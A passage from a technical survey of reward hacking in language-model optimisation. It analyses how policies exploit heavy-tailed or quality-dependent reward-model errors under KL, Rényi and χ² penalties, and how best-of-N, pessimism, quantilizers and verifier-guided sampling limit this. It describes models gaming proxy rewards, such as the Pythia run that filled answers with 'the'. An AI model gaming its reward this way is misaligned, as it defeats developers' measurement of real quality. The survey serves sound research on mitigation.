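e^(R/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β),

and when V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy improves V as if the scores had no errors. It only wastes some of its KL on raising X. With the normal distributions above, V rises by 4/β and X by 1/β, at a cost of 2.5/β² nats. At β = 1, the owner gains 4 units of V for 2.5 nats.

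A second model of optimisation leaves out KL and keeps only outputs that score above a threshold t. The result again depends on the tail of the errors. An output with V = 1 needs an error above t − 1 to qualify, while one with V = 0 needs an error above t. At t = 10, the better output is about 15,000 times more likely to qualify if the errors are standard normal, but only 1.2 times more likely if they follow the t⁻² law. As t rises, this advantage grows without limit in the normal case and disappears in the power-law case. Kwa and colleagues show that, when errors are independent of V, the average V of the kept outputs goes to infinity if the errors' tails fall off faster than any exponential and V is unbounded. The average returns to its value before selection if the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and V's tail is sufficiently lighter.

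Exponential errors fall between these cases, because the better output's advantage stays the same at every high threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed the case of a V spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, exponential errors that average 0.1 let V climb to about 0.9 and stay there. With power-law errors, V climbs and then falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection. For small power-law errors, they estimate that stricter selection starts to lower V roughly when the fraction kept falls to √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between R and V. By this rule, even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't justify keeping fewer than the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

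Heavy-tailed errors don't do this damage if V has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the errors and V both follow power laws and V's tail decays more slowly, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1. The result in this model depends on whether V or the error produces extreme values more often.

### Errors that depend on quality

The most doubtful assumption in the reassuring theorem is that V and X are independent. Kwa and colleagues leave it out of the formal statement but say in their discussion that the theorem needs it, and a simple example confirms this. Let V and X be normal with variances 1 and 4 and covariance −1.5, so that poor outputs tend to get inflated scores. Both are light-tailed, yet V falls by an average of 0.25 for each unit increase in R. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that V keeps rising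 for correlated normal variables when V varies more than X, a condition that excludes this example.

It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the reward model scores every output perfectly unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. Very high scores then almost always belong to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. V converges to 1 instead of growing forever. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs those near 1 need the least luck.)

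Dependence can also make heavy tails much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a V that is never negative and averages 1, with larger errors on worse outputs. If the errors have a t⁻² tail that starts at 1, outputs that score above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001. With a lighter t⁻⁴ tail, the average is about 0.00000001, so the lighter tail is worse in this model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors with the same mean and variance at every level of V but heavier tails at lower levels. Selection then drives V to minus infinity, because it favours the outputs with the most extreme errors.

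Gao and colleagues found that V eventually falls when a model optimises too hard against a small reward model, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are dependent.

### Whether training would find the bad policies

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training reaches one. With a heavy-tailed R, there is no best policy under a KL penalty because R can always go higher. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on the course of training. They think it more likely that R and the KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case V might grow as well.

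Kwa and colleagues are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence. If the cap is one nat, the policy in the second row of the table uses almost none of it. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and independent of X, the rest could be used to raise V by about 2.8, but the AI has little incentive to use it that way. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error and how large an error it exploits. Once the exploited errors supply most of R, lowering quality reduces the reward very little, so they expect V to end near its starting level. This guess is plausible but unproven.

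To see the failure happen, they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a reward model standing in for V and an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training software adjusted the penalty to bring the KL divergence close to a set target. R passed a billion, and the model's answers filled up with "the". This shows that ordinary training can find such a policy when the flaw is easy to discover, but a one-in-a-trillion output would not be easy to discover.

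*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) gives more evidence that the path training takes affects the result. It compares a single training run with one that periodically makes the current model the new reference for the KL penalty. In theory, k such stages at strength β lead to the same best policy as one stage at β/k. The two methods earned similar R, but the one with resets achieved significantly higher V, which a theorem about the best policy cannot explain.

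One can also object that real rewards are bounded. A model that reads texts of limited length can score only finitely many of them, so its scores have a maximum and are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues reply that the theory still applies if the maximum is large enough. A designer can keep it small by clipping the scores. If the power-law scores are clipped at 100, the construction needs about 1.4 nats to add 20 to the mean, roughly 9,000 times as much as before.

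Clipping is therefore a good defence when the extreme scores are errors, but a poor one when extreme outcomes really matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true returns are heavy-tailed. If its designer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and also applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail decays. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle on a steady value.

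The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a trained chatbot is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

Samples of this size are very unlikely to include outputs that occur once in a trillion, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a far smaller gain per nat than any in the table. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out a heavier tail elsewhere.

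These results are from 2024. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues still describe widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. But when they trained a model, under a KL penalty, to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A test on the base policy's outputs may therefore miss a heavy tail that shows up later, during optimisation.

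### Penalties other than KL

Zhang and colleagues recommend a penalty that reacts more strongly to large density ratios. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1)], averaged over outputs y of the new policy.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats has a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2 and 10.4 at order 3. Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in R for a family of heavy tails that decay like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1. Power laws have heavier tails than these. For the t⁻² law, Hölder's inequality bounds the gain at any order above 2, but not at order 2 itself. All these bounds keep R from growing without limit, but they do not guarantee any V.

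In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so the danger came entirely from the scale of the scores. They used a larger reward model to represent V. Under the KL penalty V rose and then collapsed, but under Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. They used the same coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

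Laidlaw and colleagues do get a guarantee about V. They assume that V and R have a correlation r > 0 under the base policy, and they measure change with the χ² divergence, which is the average density ratio under the new policy minus 1. If ΔV and ΔR are the changes in average V and R, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, then

ΔV ≥ (1/r) × [ΔR − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a policy that raises R by one standard deviation at χ² = 1 must raise V by at least half a standard deviation. The bound doesn't require independence or light tails, but it does require a finite variance, which the t⁻² law lacks.

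Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the usual penalty, which compares the actions that two policies take in each situation, with one that compares how often the policies visit each situation. They do this because small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee V in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that works through many steps.

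| V achieved | Pandemic policy | Diabetes care (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The penalty on situations clearly helps in the diabetes simulation, where training directly on V reached −43.4. In the chatbot test, where a larger reward model again stood in for V, choosing KL or χ² made little difference. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who cannot see V would struggle to find. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty remains vulnerable to heavy tails even when it is applied to situations instead of actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related robust training objective for correlated proxies and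 shows that it is equivalent to training with a penalty.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues (2022) took a stricter approach that does not depend on heavy tails. They call a proxy *hackable* if R ranks some policy above another that has a higher V. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their main theorem. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as V does or ranks them all equal. This is because average R and average V are both linear in how often a policy visits each situation, so unless they increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

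If the list of policies is finite, an unhackable proxy that differs from V exists under a mild condition, which the 2026 paper adds to the original theorem. The paper also extends the impossibility result to machines that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, but finds no matching exception for finite lists in that case.

Almost every practical reward is hackable by this definition, so we learn little about danger from knowing that a reward is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that the definition does not show whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic. In the normal example with independent errors, the proxy R is hackable because it ranks some policies wrongly, yet optimising it under a KL penalty raises V without limit.

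## Picking the best of many samples with an imperfect reward

The penalties in the previous section apply during training. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. *Best-of-N* sampling draws N outputs independently from the base policy π₀, scores each with the proxy reward R, and returns the highest-scoring one.

This procedure cannot make any output more than N times as likely as before. To return an output y, it has to draw y at least once in N attempts, and the chance of that is at most N × π₀(y). So

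density ratio of y ≤ N.

The KL divergence grows much more slowly. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so its density at u is N uᴺ⁻¹. That density is also the density ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives

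KL = ∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹ ln(N uᴺ⁻¹) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula is exact if scores never tie and each individual output is very improbable. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is an upper bound in other cases. Multiplying N by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

### An exploit that turns up once in a thousand draws

Suppose each draw is good with probability 0.2 (V = 1, R = 1) and an exploit with probability 0.001 (V = 0, R = 2). All other draws are worthless and score zero. Best-of-N returns a good output if it draws at least one and no exploit, so

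average V = 0.999ᴺ − 0.799ᴺ.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Average R | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 24 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

V peaks at N = 24, while R keeps rising. If the exploit had a probability of one in a million, V would peak near N = 55 and still be 0.999 at N = 1,000. It would fall to 0.37 only when N reached about a million. An exploit starts to matter when N approaches one divided by its probability. The developer usually doesn't know this number.

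Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in 2023. They chose one reward model as the "gold" standard to represent V, and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more cautious variant of best-of-N, describes a common trend in their results, where performance improves at first as N grows and then declines.

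Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the same design with small proxies of 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. With some proxies, V rose and then fell. When a proxy disagreed with V throughout, it was best not to select.

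A gold reward model is itself a learned model, so these curves measure disagreement between two networks. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the proxy score rose with N for three language models while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

### What the base policy has to cover

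Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method of this kind can do. The method may draw outputs from the base policy and see each one's probability and its R, and its cost is the number of draws. R and V both lie between 0 and a maximum m. The quality of the reward model is its squared error on ordinary outputs:

ε² = average of (R − V)² over outputs of the base policy.

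Regret here concerns a single answer. It is the average V of a good comparison policy π* minus the average V of the method.

How small the regret can be depends on *coverage*, which is how much probability the base policy gives to the outputs that π* favours. Huang and colleagues measure it in two ways:

C = average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over outputs of π*; C∞ = the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y).

Small values mean good coverage, and C is one more than the χ² divergence of the previous section. In the example, let π* be the base policy restricted to good outputs. Each good output is five times as likely under π* as under the base policy, so C and C∞ are both 5. The two differ when π* sometimes produces an output that is rare under the base policy. If π* produces an output 1% of the time that the base policy produces once in 100,000 draws, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, then C is about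 11 but C∞ is 1,000.

No method can guarantee a regret below ¼√(Cε²) when C is at least 16, however many outputs it draws. Many versions of V are consistent with the same R and ε, and drawing more outputs does not determine which one is true.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor and once N is at least C∞,

regret ≤ m e^(−N/C∞) + √(Nε²).

The exponential term accounts for the risk that none of the N draws is as good as what π* would produce. The square root accounts for errors in R. Because no density ratio exceeds N, the squared error on the returned outputs averages at most Nε². If N is about C∞ ln(m/ε), the regret is √(C∞ε²) up to a logarithmic factor. Tuned best-of-N is therefore close to the best possible whenever C∞ is about as small as C. This holds for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong and π* samples evenly from the right ones.

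When C is small but C∞ is large, the guarantee is weaker. The best choice of N then leaves a regret that shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the lower limit shrinks like ε. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which no N does better. If ε is 0.001 and the other factors are near 1, best-of-N has a regret of about 0.01, while a better method might have a regret of 0.001. The gap arises because a large N is needed to find rare good outputs, but keeping N small is the only way to limit how strongly the method favours rare outputs with wrong scores.

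### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues separate those jobs in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the policy

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (R(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy maximises average R minus a χ² penalty of strength β. Outputs that score below λ are never returned. Above λ, the density ratio rises with R in a straight line, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The method is pessimistic in that it treats a high score on a rare output as a possible mistake. It works as follows:

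1. Draw N outputs from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (R − λ)/β) averages 1 over these outputs.
3. Compute M = (m − λ)/β, the density ratio of an output with the top score.
4. Draw up to N new outputs, one at a time. Accept each with probability max(0, (R − λ)/β)/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base policy.

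In the example, with β = 0.1, λ is about 0.51 and M is about 15. The method rejects every worthless output, accepts a good one a third of the time, and always accepts an exploit. Exploits are 200 times rarer than good outputs, so the accepted output is good 98.5% of the time, slightly more often than with best-of-N at its peak. Acceptance takes about 15 draws on average, and all 100 draws are rejected in only about one run in a thousand, so raising N from 100 to a million changes almost nothing. Under a KL penalty on the same scores, even the best penalty strength gives an average V of only 0.78, because the exponential weights the exploit so heavily.

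The choice of β still matters. At β = 0.01, V falls to 0.90, and at β = 0.001 the method returns only exploits. Huang and colleagues prove that β = ε/√C brings the regret within a constant factor of the lower limit, but a developer would have to know ε and C to choose this value. The method then needs about m√C/ε draws, up to logarithmic factors. No method can reach the limit with many fewer than 1/ε draws.

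They tested the method on school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH), and the math and chemistry parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. For each prompt, they generated 20,000 answers and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with N = 8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
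|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The reported uncertainties are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the only clear gain is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K. The comparison also favours pessimism, since pessimism used the best β in each case while best-of-N had to use a very large N. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They suspect this is because every answer was either right or wrong, a setting where tuned best-of-N should do well according to their theory. The experiments support the claim that pessimism is safer when nobody has tuned N, but they barely test whether it can beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

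### Quantilizers

A developer can also fix the largest allowed density ratio in advance. Jessica Taylor proposed this while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Her *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's outputs by R and samples from the base policy, restricted to the top fraction q. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and the rest are never sampled.

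Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the harm an output does, which nobody needs to have measured. Then

average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average c under the base policy.

The bound follows from the cap on the density ratio, and it holds no matter how wrong R is. Conversely, any policy that satisfies the bound for every possible c must keep all its density ratios at or below 1/q, because c could be 1 for a single output and 0 for the rest. Among such policies, the quantilizer has the highest average R, because it gives the maximum ratio to the top-scoring outputs and zero to the others.

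Best-of-N with N = 1/q satisfies the same bound, but with a cap of 5 in the example, it reaches only V = 0.67, while the quantilizer reaches 0.995. However, the quantilizer is sensitive to q. At q = 0.5 its V is 0.4, because most of the top half is worthless, and at q = 0.001 it returns only exploits.

The guarantee depends on how rarely the base policy causes harm. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause one in every thousand. The cap also limits what the quantilizer can achieve. If the base policy would produce a plan only once in a billion draws, making that plan likely requires q close to a billionth, and the bound then allows a billion times the harm. The caps multiply over successive choices, so ten choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks where the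 base policy already does fairly well and rarely does harm.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrived at the same rule in a different way, without citing Taylor. Their version draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top N/M, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Extra draws improve the approximation without changing the cap. With M = 5 in the example, 1,000 draws give a V of about 0.97, and more draws bring it towards 0.995.

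Block also worked on the pessimism paper, and the newer paper notes that in its experiments tuned best-of-N mostly did better than pessimism, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. Sriraman and Block explain this by changing the goal to the *win rate*, which is how often the returned output has a higher V than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it puts two draws from the base policy in the wrong order. With these measures, tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though its guarantee still worsens as N grows. The guarantee for their top-fraction rule does not worsen with N, and pessimism can do arbitrarily worse than that rule.

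Win rate is a natural measure for chatbots, since people usually judge answers in pairs. It measures safety poorly because it counts how often an answer loses but not by how much. A disastrous answer lowers the win rate no more than a useless one that loses as often. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a low rate of misordered pairs does not limit the loss in average V.

### Finding the stopping point

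Khalaf and colleagues kept best-of-N and asked how to choose N. Their main result is that, as selection gets stronger, average V either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking. For an example of grokking, suppose V is 1 for the lower half of the scores and for the top 1%, and 0 in between. Average V drops from 0.51 at N = 1 to 0.07 at N = 6, then climbs above 0.99 by N = 500, so a developer who stopped increasing N at the first decline would miss the recovery.

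The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose V is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Average V is 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about averaging a fixed function to a function that itself changes with N. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the narrower result that the best-of-N curve changes direction no more often than V does as one moves up the proxy ranking. The four curves are therefore a complete list if V changes direction at most once along that ranking.

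To find the best N, Khalaf and colleagues collect outputs with both an R and a V score and replace each R by its rank u. If V(u) is the average V at rank u, the slope of the curve is zero where

∫₀¹ V(u) (1 + N ln u) uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0.

The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically and rounds N to a whole number. In the example, the solution is 24.2, which rounds to the correct answer, 24. The V scores might come from a stronger model that takes too much compute to run on every output. The method therefore requires measuring V at least once, on a sample large enough to contain the exploits.

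Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which picks the number of draws at random. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many outputs. Its density at rank u is

(1 + μu) e^(μ(u − 1)),

so no output becomes more than 1 + μ times as likely. If the scores are ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. This makes it a cheap imitation of training under a KL penalty, because the developer can change μ without retraining the model. (The KL-penalised policy that reached only 0.78 used raw scores, in which an exploit counts twice as much as a good output.)

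Randomising the number of draws doesn't remove the exploit. In the example, V under Best-of-Poisson peaks at about 0.97 near μ = 25 and falls to 0.37 at μ = 1,000. HedgeTune can choose μ the same way it chooses N. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks among the N draws at random with weights e^(λR), where λ now sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made R equal to V except in the top few percent of scores, where higher R meant lower V. With 5% of outputs affected, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% more V than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards.

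### How often real reward models fail

Gui and colleagues looked for the decline in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by R were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 points at N = 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as N exceeded 1, including Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of them, which reduced it by 7.6 points.

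They then used half the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with N = 32. A simpler measure, how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, was about as good as their own measure of the top scores at predicting where a limit would help.

The failures they found depended on details that a theorem about R and V leaves out. On MATH problems, with up to 256 answers each, a reward model called Tulu worked well when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points. Replacing the question with a placeholder removed most of that decline, so the input format may have mattered more than the missing information.

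Failures look rare in this data, but 32 answers per prompt are too few to show what happens at larger N. A developer who tested the example only up to N = 32 would see V rise from 0.20 to 0.97 and then drop by 0.004, with little sign that it would fall to 0.37 at N = 1,000.

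## Sampling whole texts with an imperfect checker

Best-of-N scores only finished outputs, so it needs a base policy that produces a good one reasonably often. Long texts with strict requirements break that condition. Let V(y) be 1 if a text y is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The aim is to draw from the base policy restricted to acceptable texts:

π*(y) = π₀(y) V(y) / Σ π₀(y′) V(y′), summed over all texts y′.

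That sum has too many terms to compute directly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, can produce about 10¹⁶⁵ different texts of 32 tokens. Replacing V(y) with e^(R(y)/β) gives the best policy under a KL penalty, so sampling from that policy without retraining the model is the same kind of problem.

Rejection sampling avoids the sum by drawing whole texts from the base policy until one passes. The result is exact, but the average number of draws is one divided by the pass rate. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen for a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and only 6 of 10,000 attempts passed. In their simplest theoretical example, the base policy picks each letter of a text at random from a, b and c, and the text passes if it contains no c. A 100-letter text passes with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰,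 so rejection sampling needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ draws on average.

### Guiding the text token by token

It is wasteful to finish a text that already contains a c. A *process verifier* is a learned function that scores unfinished outputs by how likely they are to end well. The ideal score for a partial text s is

g(s) = the probability that the base policy, continuing from s, ends in an acceptable text.

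With this function one can sample from π* exactly, one token at a time, by choosing the next token t with probability

π*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) × g(st) / g(s),

where st is s with t added. In the example, each letter takes 1.5 attempts on average, so a text of 100 letters takes 150 attempts at single letters. The saving depends on which density ratio matters. An acceptable text is 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely under π* as under π₀, but an acceptable letter is only 1.5 times as likely.

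Computing g is usually as hard as the original problem, so developers approximate it with a trained network, ĝ. They let the base policy write many texts, check how each one ends, and train ĝ to predict the result from the opening part. *Forward sampling* uses ĝ in place of g and never backtracks.

### How small errors compound

Suppose every score is within 5% of the truth. At each step, forward sampling divides the score of one continuation by a weighted average of the scores of all of them. If the first is 5% too high and the average 5% too low, the token becomes 1.05/0.95 times as likely as it should be. After 100 tokens, the probability of the whole text can be wrong by a factor of

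(1.05/0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000.

Errors reach this size only if they are all in the same direction and favour an unlikely token at every step. With two equally good options per step, the factor is at most 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Random errors would partly cancel, but a trained network's errors are often systematic.

Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a verifier that overrates every partial text ending in the letter a. If the excess is 10%, forward sampling picks that letter about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This shifts the expected number of a's by half a standard deviation over 100 letters and by almost five standard deviations over 10,000, where the sampled texts hardly resemble the intended ones. Another of their verifiers gives accurate scores one token late. Each score doesn't depend on the newest token, so forward sampling gets no guidance and reproduces the base policy.

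The errors do not compound if every partial score equals the average of the scores one token later, weighted by π₀. A ĝ with this property is the exact function for a slightly different goal, and forward sampling achieves that goal exactly. Ordinary verifier training does not enforce this property.

Always choosing the highest-scoring next token does not solve the problem either, even if the scores are exact. Suppose a text of 20 binary tokens is worth 1 if its first token and last ten tokens are all 0, 1/512 if its first token is 1, and nothing otherwise. Starting with 0 is worth 1/1,024 on average, so a greedy search starts with 1 and produces a text worth 1/512. Sampling each token in proportion to its exact score starts with 0 a third of the time and then always produces a text worth 1. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring partial texts, fails in the same way as greedy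 search if it keeps too few.

### A walk that can step back

In 1989, Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum solved a similar problem in approximate counting, which was to draw a random solution to a set of constraints given only a rough count of how many solutions extend each partial one. Earlier methods fixed one variable at a time and compounded the errors in the counts. Sinclair and Jerrum used a random walk that could also undo its latest choice. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt this walk to language models and call the result VGB. The count of solutions corresponds to g when the base policy is uniform.

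The partial texts form a tree, with the empty text at the root and finished texts at the leaves. At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it moves from the partial text s to a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to these weights:

- removing the last token: ĝ(s)
- adding token t: π₀(t | s) × ĝ(st)

No token can be removed at the root or added to a finished text. The method scores each finished text with its true V, so it requires an exact check at the end.

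In a simple example, texts have two tokens, each a or b, and the base policy writes all four texts equally often. Only aa, ba and bb are acceptable. The true scores for the first token are g(a) = 1/2 and g(b) = 1, but a poor verifier scores both at 3/4, so forward sampling picks each half the time. Only one acceptable text starts with a, so aa has probability 1/2, while ba and bb have probability 1/4 each.

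When the walk leaves a, it returns to the root with probability 3/5, because the weights are 3/4 for going back and 1/2 for going on to aa. At b, the weight for going back is also 3/4 but the weight for going on is 1, so the walk returns with probability 3/7. The walk therefore backs out of the overrated branch, a, more often.

To see that this correction is exact in the long run, give each link in the tree, from a partial text s to st, the weight

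π₀(st) × ĝ(st),

where π₀(st) is the probability that the base policy's text begins with st. The walk chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to their weights. Its *stationary distribution*, the share of time it spends at each position in the long run, is proportional to the total weight of the links there. In the example, the root gets 6/24, a gets 5/24, b gets 7/24, and each acceptable leaf gets 2/24. The leaves are equal, so each has a share of 1/3 among finished texts.

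The same argument works for any tree. Each finished text has only one link, whose weight is π₀(y) V(y), so the long-run shares of finished texts match π* regardless of the scores inside the tree. Those scores affect only how long the walk takes and how much of that time it spends on unfinished texts.

| Text | Target | Forward sampling | Walk, stopped at its first leaf | Walk, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
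| aa | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| ba | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| bb | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The fourth column matters because Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first leaf in their experiments to save time. In this tree, the shortcut removes only about half of the bias.

An exact check of finished texts is a strong requirement if V is what people really want. If a proxy R scores the leaves instead, the walk samples from the base policy reweighted by R, including R's mistakes. If the final scores are within 5% of the truth, no text's probability is wrong by more than about 11%, because this error enters once and does not compound. Accepting an exploit is a more serious error. In the best-of-N example, good outputs had probability 0.2 and exploits 0.001. Sampling from everything the checker accepts returns an exploit 0.5% of the time, and running the sampler longer does not raise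 this rate, because it only brings the sampler closer to a fixed distribution. Best-of-1,000 returns an exploit 63% of the time, because drawing more samples pushes best-of-N towards higher scores.

### How long the walk takes

The *mixing time* of a random walk is the number of steps it needs before its position follows the stationary distribution to within a chosen error. Suppose that every score inside the tree is within a factor k of the truth, in either direction, and that the check at the end is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk comes within δ of π* after a number of steps proportional to

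k⁴ H² log(1/δ),

where H is the length of the text and the formula leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. At that point, the walk is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8kH). If it is not, one runs it again, which raises the total to about H³. Making the walk wait longer at the leaves brings the total back to H². Scores within 5% make k⁴ about 1.23, so the errors that could distort forward sampling by a factor of 22,000 raise this bound by only 23%. Scores wrong by a factor of 2 raise it by a factor of 16.

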